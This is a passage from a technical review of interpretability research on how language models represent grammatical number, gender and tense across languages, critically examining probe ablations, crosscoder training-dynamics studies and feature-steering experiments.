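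An equivalent test for the probe ablation would be to train a probe to detect sentences containing any of a random group of words, then remove that probe's top 32 features. If its performance dropped as much as that of the plural and feminine probes, the size of their drop would not be evidence about grammar.

### Shared against unshared features

The contrast between the ablations is more informative than the size of any one drop, because shared and unshared features were both listed for having a large effect on some probe. Brinkmann and colleagues found that removing the few shared features does considerable harm to the probes. If each language had its own plural features, the probes would depend mainly on those, and removing the shared ones should do little harm. The result is therefore evidence against fully separate features, at least among those the probes read. It also suggests that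 the shared features in the overlap count aren't just weak entries near the bottom of the lists.

Still, the shared and unshared groups differ in size, which could by itself make their ablation results differ. Suppose French and Turkish share 21 of their 32 plural features, the highest reported overlap, so that at most 11 of the French features are unshared. Suppose also that a French sentence with a plural gets a probe score of 3.0, and that each feature contributes 0.2 to it. Removing the 11 unshared features lowers the score to 0.8, and the probe still classifies the sentence correctly. Removing the 21 shared features lowers it to −1.2, and the probe gets the sentence wrong. Only the shared features would then look necessary, even though every feature contributes the same amount.

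The groups probably also differ in strength. With a cut-off at 32, a feature that ranks fifth in French and 25th in Spanish makes both lists, but one that ranks 30th in French and 35th in Spanish misses the Spanish list. If no other language lists it either, it counts as French only. The cut-off therefore labels some weak features as unshared even if many languages use them. In the top quarter, strength is part of the definition, since the authors ranked features by the size of their effect as well as by the number of languages.

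Brinkmann and colleagues take the small gap between 64% and 61% as a sign that the most widely shared features explain most of the probes' behaviour. But the probes were already close to guessing at 64%, so removing the other three quarters of the shared features couldn't have lowered accuracy much further, even if the probes rely on them. Removing only those three quarters would show how much they contribute.

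Making the groups comparable is hard. Comparing 11 shared features with 11 unshared ones would control for the difference in number. Matching their strengths too would leave nothing to measure, because two groups that contribute the same amount to every sentence's score must produce the same accuracy when removed. This kind of ablation can only show how much of a probe's score comes from each group. It would be simpler to report that share directly for each language and grammatical value, along with the average contribution of a shared and an unshared feature.

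A better control would exclude the tested language when selecting features. For Turkish, this would mean identifying shared plural features from every other language and then removing them from the Turkish probe. Removing the same number of other features that are equally active in Turkish would provide a baseline. A larger drop in performance for the plural features would be good evidence that the Turkish probe relies on features found in other languages, since nothing about Turkish would have influenced which plural features were chosen. Removing the same features from a past-tense probe would check that they are specific to plural rather than tracking something general, like sentence length. These tests would need little beyond the existing probes and dictionaries.

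### Encoding and use

Even with all these controls, the experiment would measure only how well a probe can read a grammatical value from the activations at layer 16. It would not test the model's choice of verb form, which depends on the subject and not on whether the sentence contains a plural word.

Ablating the shared features lowered the accuracy of the probes. *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), the authors' online summary, instead describes the result as a drop to near chance in the model's own ability to predict "grammatical properties (e.g., subject-verb agreement)".

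In their limitations section, Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish between encoding a concept and being able to use it when generating text, which they call "knowing vs. saying". They suggest that understanding and producing a concept may be intrinsically different for a model, which would explain why some features that mattered to a probe had no similar effect on the generated text. A simpler explanation is that the model's later layers may use different directions from those the probe uses.

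Antverg and Belinkov tested the difference between what neurons encode and what the model uses. They ranked neurons in three ways, one of which involved no probe. For number, the probe-free ranking ordered neurons by how much their average activation differed between singular and plural words. This ranking didn't stand out at selecting neurons for a probe. But when they altered the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions, they found that the model used this ranking's neurons more than those from either probe-based ranking. The information that probes could read only partly overlapped with the information that the model used.

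The ranking without a probe was also the most consistent across languages. For number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. Lists based on probes may therefore understate how much of what the model uses is shared across languages. However, a ranking by raw differences could also favour neurons that have large values in every language.

The corresponding test for dictionary features is to remove them, run the remaining layers and check whether the model still assigns *bark* a higher probability than *barks* after *the dogs*.

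## Features that decide the verb form, and how they merge during training

Marks and colleagues scored dictionary features by their effect on a model's choice of verb in English. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) extended the method to six languages and several stages of a model's training. They conclude that cross-language features gradually replace single-language ones. Their feature lists only partly support this, because the clearest plural feature shared by all six languages loses most of its influence as training goes on.

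### Scoring a feature by its effect on the verb

After "The dogs", a model gives some probability to *bark* and some to *barks*. Bayazit and colleagues compare the two with

m = log p(wrong form) − log p(right form)

A feature's indirect effect is the change in m from setting that feature to zero. Suppose the intact model gives *bark* a probability of 2% and *barks* 0.2%. With natural logarithms, m is −2.3. If zeroing a plural feature changes the probabilities to 1% and 0.5%, m rises to −0.7, an effect of 1.6. A positive effect means that the feature favoured the right form. If zeroing another feature halves both probabilities, m stays at −2.3 and the effect is zero. Features that make barking a more likely topic without favouring either form therefore have an effect of zero.

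In the probe experiments, each feature added a fixed amount to a sum. Here the altered vector passes through all the remaining layers, so the features' effects may not add up. For example, if two features both carry the plural, removing just one could do little harm because the other remains. Integrated gradients also becomes an approximation, since the slope can change as the feature gets weaker.

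### The English precedent

Marks and colleagues tested Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and Gemma-2-2B, a larger one from Google. The simplest prompts contained only a subject, such as "The parents". Two harder types put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with *athlete* even though *managers* is closer. In the fourth type, the missing verb belonged inside the relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers", which could continue with *like*.

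The dictionaries covered the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Marks and colleagues collected the features with the largest effects into a circuit, then set everything outside it to its average value. They scored the result as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where

- m(C) is the average log-probability difference with only the circuit left intact;
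- m(M) is the same average for the whole model;
- m(∅) is the average with every component set to its mean.

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference for the right verb, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. A node is one feature at one token position, so a feature that matters at two positions counts twice. Explaining half of the behaviour with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The reverse test, which is closer to the probe ablation, removed nodes from the circuit. Removing only a few eliminated the models' ability to choose the right verb, while the same damage required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Unlike the probe ablation, this test shows that the models themselves depend on these features when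 they choose a verb, at least in English.

The figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, some nodes are reconstruction errors rather than features. Each error is a whole vector of unexplained activity, and the circuits fail badly without the errors from the residual stream. Second, the comparison with neurons depended on the choice of neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons inside the MLPs instead of the MLPs' outputs, and ranked them with a newer attribution method from *RelP* (2025). About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores. Dictionaries are therefore not the only way to get small circuits, although features may still be easier to label. Human raters gave Marks and colleagues' agreement features in Pythia an average of 62 out of 100 for interpretability, and the agreement neurons 30.

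To see how the features work together, Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits for prompts like "The girl that the teacher sees", where the correct next word is *has*. Some features respond to the number of *girl* and directly promote matching verb forms. Others mark where the relative clause begins and ends, which helps attention carry the number of *girl* to the last token, where other features promote *has* or *have*. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout the noun phrase and track its number. These small circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they explain about a fifth of the behaviour.

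In both models, the circuits for relative clauses and for phrases like *near the cars* share over 85% of their features. This shows that a model can reuse features across sentence structures, though not that it reuses them across languages. A feature can also matter for agreement without representing number. For example, a feature that marks the end of a clause has a large effect on the verb, but would be equally useful for singular and plural subjects.

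### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. One could train a separate SAE on each, but feature 500 in one dictionary would have nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Bayazit and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. In the notation used for SAEs above, it writes the activation vector at checkpoint c as

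x(c) = b(c) + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ(c) + ε(c)

and computes the strength of each feature from all the checkpoints together:

fᵢ = max(0, aᵢ + Σ_c wᵢ(c) · x(c))

where

- x(c) is the vector that checkpoint c produces for a given token;
- b(c) and ε(c) are that checkpoint's starting point and reconstruction error;
- vᵢ(c) is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c;
- fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this token, the same number for every checkpoint;
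- wᵢ(c) and aᵢ are learned weights and a learned offset.

Training minimizes

Σ_c ‖ε(c)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖vᵢ(c)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and λ, here 2, sets the price of using features. The directions no longer have a fixed length. If a concept is absent from an early checkpoint, the crosscoder can save on the penalty by making its direction there almost zero, so the lengths give a rough indication of when a feature exists.

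A crosscoder feature has the same activation fᵢ at every checkpoint, so the words it responds to are fixed. It therefore cannot begin as an English plural detector and later extend to French. The crosscoder can only show an English feature losing influence while a cross-language feature gains it, and "merging" is an interpretation of that replacement.

To track influence, Bayazit and colleagues compute the indirect effect of each feature at each checkpoint and divide by the total. They call this the relative indirect effect:

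RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σ_k |IE(k)|

where k runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. A feature with effects of 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints has the values 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. So does a feature with effects of 16, 3 and 1, because the ratio describes timing and not importance. It also drops the sign, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that helps from one that pushes towards the wrong verb.

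### How far the estimates have been checked

Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects with integrated gradients. In an appendix, they checked the estimates against real ablations in two mostly English models, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. For each of four English agreement tasks, they took the ten features with the largest effects, removed them one at a time and measured how much m changed at two checkpoints. They then ranked the features by the ratio of the two changes and compared this ranking with the one given by the relative indirect effect. The average rank correlation was 0.95 in both models, where 1 means identical rankings. Ranking features by the lengths of their directions gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.84.

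This is good evidence that the measure identifies the checkpoint at which an English feature matters more, but it doesn't show how many verbs the model gets wrong without the feature. The appendix doesn't include the same check for BLOOM-1B, the multilingual model, so the results for six languages rest on estimated effects. Bayazit and colleagues warn that gradient methods don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. The risk is probably modest, because Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients tracked exact effects well in Pythia-70M.

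### Six languages in BLOOM

For the multilingual experiment, Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder on middle-layer activations from BLOOM-1B checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Accuracy on agreement rose sharply within the first 6 billion tokens and levelled off after 55 billion, while the activations kept changing. The crosscoder has 16,384 features, about 118 of which are active on a typical token.

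The test items came from MultiBLiMP, limited to pairs in which a single token separates the right form from the wrong one. One Spanish item, for example, contrasts *fue* with *fui*, the third-person and first-person forms of the same verb. The languages differed greatly in how much text the model had seen:

| Language | Share of training text | Test items | Gender items included |
|---|---|---|---|
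| English | 35% | 575 | No |
| French | 15% | 1,593 | No |
| Spanish | 13% | 1,242 | No |
| Portuguese | 6% | 1,481 | Yes |
| Arabic | 5% | 692 | Yes |
| Hindi | 2% | 964 | Yes |

All six languages have items for number and person. Anything the study finds about gender can involve only Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi.

The authors labelled the top ten features at each checkpoint by reading the passages that activated them most, with help from native speakers where necessary. Some examples come from a second collection of English and French agreement sentences, CLAMS. The last three columns give each feature's relative indirect effect:

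| Feature | Responds to | Languages | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7122 | Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 15248 | The word *that* | English | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 10388 | Plural nouns | All six | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 12140 | Relative pronouns | All but Hindi | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 12525 | Words for "boss" | All but Arabic | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
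| 6997 | Names | All six | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 15193 | Punctuation and brackets | All but Portuguese, plus Chinese | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Bayazit and colleagues take lists like this as evidence of consolidation. Early in training, the model has a main-verb detector for English only, and the cross-language features specific to that stage mostly detect punctuation, which looks similar in many languages. Features with more abstract roles in several languages appear later. The English main-verb detector and the names feature fit this account well.

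The plural feature contradicts it. Feature 10388 responds to words such as English *players* and Arabic *al-nās*, "the people", and it is the closest thing in the study to a shared representation of plural. Yet 83% of its total effect belongs to the earliest checkpoint and only 3% to the last. A separate crosscoder, trained on the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, has another plural-noun feature for English, French and Spanish. That feature promotes plural verbs, and 78% of its effect comes at 550 million tokens. So some sharing of plural seems to exist almost from the start. (It may be less complete than the labels suggest. The crosscoder computes a feature's strength from all its checkpoints together, so the early model might not recognise plurals in every listed language by itself.)

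Other features for number never become shared. On the English MultiBLiMP items alone, the labelled number features in the top ranks were all English-only: two for regular plural nouns, one for plural nouns at the start of a sentence and one for *they*. Feature 4332, for regular plurals, still has 26% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Features for person look more shared. The French list includes a feature for "we" active in Arabic, French, Portuguese and Spanish, and one for plural "you" active in Arabic, English, French and Hindi. But both respond to pronouns, so they could just reflect learned translations between a few very common words.

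The test sentences also influence the results. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the "boss" feature ranks highly because the noun is so common in their data. The feature is shared and affects the verb, but it doesn't represent singular or plural.

### An overlap that dips and then rises

To measure sharing more systematically, Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten features with the largest effects for each language and type of agreement, then counted how many the languages shared. For number, the overlap was moderate after 6 billion training tokens. It fell slightly at 55 billion among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, then rose well above its earlier level at 341 billion. The overlap also dipped for the other types of agreement.

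BLOOM is about equally accurate at 55 and 341 billion training tokens, so the extra overlap wasn't necessary for producing the correct verb forms. Sharing features may still have other benefits, such as freeing capacity, but the study doesn't test this.

Reorganisation after accuracy levels off isn't unique to multilingual models. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked English agreement in Pythia-1B without using a sparse-autoencoder dictionary. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training. After that, its circuit shrank, and a different attention head took over from the two that had carried the subject's number to the verb. Some of the rise in BLOOM's overlap could therefore come from a general simplification that has little to do with handling multiple languages.

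The features that the languages share at the end of training are also less grammatical than their count suggests. The English and French lists share seven features that matter almost only at 341 billion tokens. Two respond to punctuation and brackets, and the other five are unlabelled because no linguistic role was identified for them. None is a known feature for number or person. The unlabelled features may well have grammatical roles that are hard to recognise from examples, but for now they are weak evidence for a shared plural feature.

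Bayazit and colleagues make a similar observation about Hindi, where most of the overlap with other languages comes from punctuation and bracket features. A raw count of shared features can then be very misleading. Suppose two languages share five of their top ten features, and four of those five respond to punctuation. Their overlap, by intersection over union, is 5/15, or 33%. Removing the four punctuation features leaves each language with six features, only one of them shared, so the overlap falls to 1/11, or 9%.

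Punctuation features can be relevant to agreement. A comma or bracket often marks the edge of a clause, and Marks and colleagues found that features for such boundaries help carry number from the subject to the verb. A model could use the same boundary features across languages and still represent plural separately in each. Counting shared features can't distinguish this from a shared representation of plural unless someone also labels the features.

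The same caution applies to Brinkmann and colleagues' counts, because they labelled only a few of the shared features. But their feature lists for different grammatical values had little in common on average, so punctuation is unlikely to explain most of the overlap they found.

### Why Hindi and Arabic stay apart

After 341 billion training tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese share many of their top features, while Hindi and Arabic share fewer. The separation is clearest in the Hindi list of 18 features. All 16 labelled features respond only to Hindi, and the two unlabelled ones also appear on the French list.

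Many of the Hindi features concern aspect, which fits Hindi grammar, in which perfective verbs often agree with the object. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as covering only subject agreement, so the test should contain no sentences with object agreement. But the model still has to determine that the verb agrees with the subject in a given sentence, which requires information about aspect. Ordinary subject-verb agreement in English and French doesn't require this step.

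Two other Hindi features respond to the possessive markers *kā* and *kī*, which correspond roughly to English *'s*. The marker takes the gender of the thing possessed, so *kī* shows that a feminine noun is coming. A model can use this cue to get gender right in Hindi, but not in Portuguese or Arabic. Even if BLOOM also had a shared feature for "feminine", features for cues like this one could keep it off a list of only ten features.

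Bayazit and colleagues suggest complex agreement, scarce training text and a different script as reasons for the separation. The study can't fully isolate the effect of each. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Portuguese and Arabic had nearly the same share, 6% and 5%, yet Portuguese groups with the other languages in Latin script and Arabic doesn't. Ancestry can't be the whole explanation either. Hindi is related to English and Arabic isn't, but Arabic shared more features than Hindi in a crosscoder that compared only the last two checkpoints. The researchers attribute this to Arabic's larger share of the training text.

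These findings don't directly contradict those of Brinkmann and colleagues, who included Hindi and Arabic in their counts and found several features shared across nearly all the languages for most values. Their models were several times larger, their lists held 32 features instead of ten, and their probing task didn't require identifying the noun that controls the verb, a step in which Hindi differs from English and French.

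### Separate languages first, then shared meanings

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found a similar sequence in llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to the final step, 988,240. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and for each feature they collected up to 50 texts that activated it most. They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of its texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

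At the start of training, most features were mixed, responding to apparently random fragments in both English and Japanese. In the middle of training, most became more specific to one language. At step 10,000, one feature responded to the English word *known* and another to the Japanese word for "equipment". Most features then shifted back towards mixed, and by the end some responded to the same idea in both languages, such as the definition of a term or a description of a substance's smell and colour.

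The high early proportion of mixed features is another example of overlap without shared meaning. Inaba and colleagues avoided misreading it because they also classified 100 features at each checkpoint by hand. Their separate dictionaries can't follow an individual feature from one checkpoint to the next, but unlike the crosscoder, they don't force a feature to respond to the same words throughout training. Results from both methods suggest that much cross-language structure develops late. However, Inaba and colleagues didn't test grammar or remove any features, so their result is about meaning in general and doesn't show when a shared plural feature develops.

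A model trained on several languages might also share features simply because it has limited capacity. Zhou and Salhan (2025) therefore propose comparing SAE features across models that each learn only one language, in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*.

### The missing multilingual ablation

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have removed shared dictionary features and then measured how accurately the model handles agreement in several languages. Recent work on related questions examines attention heads instead. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studies their role in agreement, and *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studies their role in translation.

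A convenient first test would be to set feature 10388 to zero in BLOOM's checkpoint at 6 billion tokens, where its estimated effect is larger than at later checkpoints, and count the errors on MultiBLiMP's number items in all six languages. If the model uses this feature to choose verb forms, errors should increase after plural subjects in Hindi and Arabic as well as in English, and change little after singular ones. Removing an equally active punctuation feature would show how many errors to expect from any ablation. Items that test grammatical person would be another control, because a plural feature should have little effect on the choice between *fue* and *fui*.

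## Steering one feature during translation and text generation

Brinkmann and colleagues tested how shared features affect the text a model writes by forcing the features on rather than removing them. While the model translated a sentence, they held one feature at an extreme strength and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. One feature was often enough to change the translation. Later experiments on tense gave weaker and less clear results, partly because forcing a feature on and removing it can have very different effects.

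### Clamping

The method, clamping, starts by splitting the residual-stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and its error. Brinkmann and colleagues gave one feature in the reconstruction a new strength, added the original error back and let the remaining layers run as usual. All the other terms cancel out, so the altered vector is

x′ = x + (k × Mᵢ − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ

where x, vᵢ and fᵢ(x) are, as before, the original vector, the feature's direction and its strength on this token. Mᵢ is the feature's highest strength in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text, and k is a multiple that the authors chose by trying several.

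If k × Mᵢ equals the feature's own strength, the vector doesn't change. Keeping the error means that any change in the text comes from the altered feature and not from flaws in the reconstruction.

A clamp can still disturb other features. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the vector at *dogs* is (4, 5), with plural at strength 5. Forcing the past feature to 10 changes the vector to (12, −1), but plural stays at 5 because the two features' directions are at right angles. Forcing the feminine feature to 10 instead gives (−6, 5), and plural drops to zero. A stronger clamp has a larger effect on every direction that isn't at a right angle to the clamped one.

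Brinkmann and colleagues clamped the feature only at the last token at each step of generation, because this helped prevent degenerate text. The activations for the source sentence were therefore unchanged, and later layers could still use the present-tense information in them. To change the translation, the clamp had to override that information.

### Four languages and three categories

The experiment tested tense (past or present), gender (masculine or feminine) and number (singular or plural) in English, French, German and Turkish, except for gender in Turkish, which has none. Each prompt contained two sample translations followed by a new sentence. The test sentences were minimal pairs, some built on templates from CausalGym. The authors kept only those where Llama-3-8B already preferred the correct form, which was nearly all of them.

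For each category, they hand-picked the feature whose activations were easiest to interpret from the shared features in their overlap count. They allowed clamped values far below or far above the observed range. A negative value pushes the vector opposite the feature's direction.

Each setting used 64 sentences, and a trial counted as a success when the probe's prediction for the category changed. The paper plots the success rates by category and translation direction but doesn't give the values. It reports that steering one feature is often enough, but that for some categories it often isn't. With 64 sentences, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so small differences between directions mean little.

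Successful steering is evidence against fully separate features, but it doesn't show that the languages share the feature equally. The clamped value needed tuning for each category and language, and a feature that needs much stronger clamping in Turkish than in English may be only loosely connected to the Turkish past tense.

To check clamps for side effects, Brinkmann and colleagues also ran the probes for the other categories. They defined selectivity as the proportion of translations in which none of those probes' outputs changed, and found that interference was rare. By this definition, a clamp that does nothing is perfectly selective. Suppose a clamp changes the tense in only ten of 64 sentences, and also changes the gender in four of those. Its selectivity is 60/64, or 94%, although 40% of its successes had a side effect. Some side effects are also required by grammar, as when an English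 translation loses its gender marking because *she* changes to *they*.

The test sentences were simple and artificial, so the authors repeated the interventions on Flores-101, a collection of ordinary sentences with translations in 101 languages. They show selected examples in which the output changed as intended, but acknowledge that some interventions failed and others produced degenerate text, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

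### Probes as judges

To score a translation, Brinkmann and colleagues fed it back into the model with the clamp off and applied the probe to the result. The clamped feature could therefore affect the score only by changing the translated text, whereas in the ablation experiment it could affect the probe directly.

But the probe is a crude test of that text. It only detects that a plural is present, so it could easily accept ungrammatical text such as *the scientists discovers*. Repeated tokens, a known result of clamping too hard, can also change the probe's output because it works on a sum over all the tokens. If an ordinary translation scores −1 and one of its words contributes 0.5, three more copies of that word raise the score to 0.5 and change the output from no to yes.

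Clamping random features just as strongly would show how often such accidents happen, but the paper doesn't report this control. The researchers limited the experiment to a few languages so that they could check translations by hand, which makes it unlikely that most of the successes are spurious.

Even a perfect judge couldn't tell from the output whether the clamp had affected agreement. Suppose *the scientist discovers* becomes French *les scientifiques découvrent*, with a plural noun and a plural verb. The clamp was on at every step, so it pushed the noun and the verb towards the plural separately, and the verb might have become plural even after a singular noun. Releasing the clamp after the noun would show whether the verb still agrees with the noun.

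### Tense in eight languages

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in Llama-3.1-8B using English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They first used causal tracing to find where the model processes tense. A typical prompt was "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence up to and including the word *she*. They added random noise to the embeddings of the words that carry tense, then restored the clean activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct verb's probability returned. When they restored the output of the attention layers, recovery peaked around layer 16 across the languages.

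This suggests that the model processes tense at a similar depth in each language, but French and Hindi could still use entirely different directions at that depth. The correct verb, *ate*, is also in the prompt, so some of the recovery may come from copying that word rather than from processing tense.

In the multiple-choice steering test, the model had to complete a sentence such as *Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman* by answering with the letter for *barks*, *barked* or *will bark*. Tumurchuluun and colleagues multiplied the strengths of several features by a factor α at layer 15, layer 16 or both. With α = 5, a feature at strength 2 goes to 10, but one at zero stays at zero. Unlike clamping, this method can only amplify features that are already active, for example because the sentence contains *yesterday*.

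The researchers compared a public dictionary trained mostly on English with their own, trained on seven languages. Inserting the mostly English dictionary without any steering reduced accuracy on English past-tense items from 81% to 13%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Their multilingual dictionary left accuracy almost unchanged. The drop occurred because the researchers replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and left out the error. If they had kept the error, inserting either dictionary without steering would have changed nothing. A lack of other languages in the training data does not explain the drop, because the task was in English.

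With the multilingual dictionary, they selected features and scaling factors on English prompts, then tested the same features in English and German. The table gives the best result for each target tense, all with α = 5:

| Language | Features amplified | Accuracy on past items | Accuracy on present items | Accuracy on future items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| English | Past | 84% | 36% | 85% |
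| English | Present | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| English | Future | 83% | 38% | 87% |
| German | None | 63% | 60% | 44% |
| German | Past | 68% | 65% | 42% |
| German | Present | 53% | 72% | 38% |
| German | Future | 66% | 64% | 44% |

The largest English gains are 11 percentage points, for present and future. Steering with the past features raised English accuracy by nine points on future items and only three on past items, although pushing the model towards *barked* should raise accuracy on past items and lower it on future ones. The overlap between the feature lists helps to explain this. All six features on the past list and all 11 on the present list are also among the 24 on the future list, and many of them may simply help the model connect a word like *yesterday* or *tomorrow* with the right answer.

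The German result for the present tense is more convincing. Accuracy rose by 12 points on present items and fell by 10 on past items and 6 on future items, as expected from a push towards the present. The features came from English prompts, and the dictionary's training text contained no German, so the result is reasonable evidence of a shared representation.

Steering the future features brought no gain in German. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect that a difference in word order is the reason. German splits the verb in the future tense and puts the second half at the end, as in *sie wird einen Apfel essen* ("she will eat an apple"). A split verb also fits poorly into a single gap. The other six languages were not tested with steering, so for them the broader claim of a language-independent tense representation rests on tracing and probes.

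Every steering prompt also contained an expression of time, which makes it hard to separate the grammatical past from the idea of an earlier time. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of English tense and aspect, leaves to future work whether a model represents "past" in the same way for *he was* and *yesterday*, and whether tense representations are independent of language.

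### A weak effect on the past tense

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, covered many more phenomena in the same model, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each, they collected 50 counterfactual pairs, consisting of a sentence with the phenomenon and a minimally edited version without it. Their pair for the English plural is *I like these books* and *I like these book*. They scored each feature by

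FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

where

- FRC is the feature's score, which they call feature representation confidence;
- PS is the probability that a feature that was off turns on when the phenomenon is added;
- PN is the probability that a feature that was on turns off when the phenomenon is removed.

A feature with a PS of 0.9 and a PN of 0.1 scores 0.18, so a high score requires both to be high. GPT-4o then checked the ten best candidates. The pairs need to be chosen carefully because *these book* is ungrammatical, and a feature that is active only in well-formed phrases could score well without representing plural.

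Jing and colleagues matched 24 phenomena across English and Chinese and measured the share of the English features that were also on the Chinese list. Overlap was higher for semantics (meaning) and pragmatics (language use in context, such as politeness) than for syntax and morphology (word forms). It was also higher in the first 16 layers than in the last 16.

The low overlap for morphology may be consistent with the shared number features in other studies, since only two of the 24 phenomena were morphological, and Mandarin has no tense endings and little plural marking. The overlap also depends on which language's total is used as the denominator. If English has three features for a phenomenon and Chinese has ten, including those three, the overlap is 100%, but dividing by the Chinese total instead would make it 30%.

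For the steering test, the authors set a feature to 10 to enhance a phenomenon or to zero to ablate it. GPT-4o compared the new text with the original and judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. Random features from the same layer served as controls:

| Phenomenon | Enhancement, chosen features | Enhancement, controls | Ablation, chosen features | Ablation, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
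| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verbs | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

These rates can only be interpreted by comparing them with the controls. Ablating the chosen features succeeded 48% of the time, but removing random features also counted as a success 44% of the time. The enhancement effect for past tense is small too. If each rate comes from 50 texts, enhancement succeeded in six texts with the chosen features and in two with the controls. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

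The strength of 10 may have been part of the problem. The past-tense feature came from layer 8, where the features selected for English morphology had an average peak activation of 0.35 on sentences containing the relevant phenomenon, so 10 was nearly 30 times the usual peak. When Jing and colleagues enhanced the past-tense feature and asked for a story, the output contained many more past-tense forms but became incoherent. The judge was also instructed to consider accuracy and coherence, so the 12% may understate how strongly the feature promotes past forms.

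### Features that back each other up

Jing and colleagues offer another explanation for weak ablation results: several features may control the same phenomenon, so the rest can compensate when one is ablated. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, in which setting their tense features to zero lowered accuracy on the target tense by at most three points.

Suppose the log-odds of the model choosing a past form over a present one start at −4, and each of four past-tense features adds 2 when active at its normal strength.

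| Original sentence | Intervention | Log-odds | Probability of past form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | None | 4 | 98% |
| Past | Remove one feature | 2 | 88% |
| Past | Remove three features | −2 | 12% |
| Present | None | −4 | 2% |
| Present | Turn one feature on at normal strength | −2 | 12% |
| Present | Force one feature to four times its normal strength | 4 | 98% |

The four features together determine the tense, but changing one of them at normal strength has little effect in either direction. A single feature needs an abnormal strength to match the combined effect of all four. This may be why clamping so often needs large values, and why a feature can be good for steering even though removing it has little effect.

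Jing and colleagues tried changing up to four features at once in layer 26 for politeness and simile, but the advantage over the controls barely grew. It should have grown a lot if backup features in that layer were the whole explanation. The backups could be in other layers, or damage to the text could have hidden the effect. The study didn't include a joint intervention for past tense, so redundancy is a plausible but not established explanation there.

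### Simpler methods and better features

A feature that represents the right thing may still not work well for steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

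Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Difference-in-means, which adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on other texts, scored 0.239. SAE features scored 0.165, and choosing the features that best detected a concept didn't help (0.157).

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low SAE scores are partly due to poor labels. The automatic labels they used tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract features.

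Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) argue that the main problem in steering is the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely to come next. Steering with an input feature for the word *primary* did nothing useful at moderate strength and made the model repeat *school* at high strength. Steering with an output feature for *hair* produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

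To find output features, Arad and colleagues activate each feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words its direction favours become more likely. On AxBench's concepts in the larger Gemma model, removing features with low output scores raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that Wu and colleagues published. However, their own scores were already higher than those before filtering, so the filter accounts for a factor of only about 1.9 in the first layer and 1.2 in the second. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the average, so a higher average doesn't mean that every concept is steered better.

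Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*, in which they used labelled data to select and label SAE features. Their results came close to those of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Together, the two replies make a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs, though prompting still did far better than the filtered features of Arad and colleagues.

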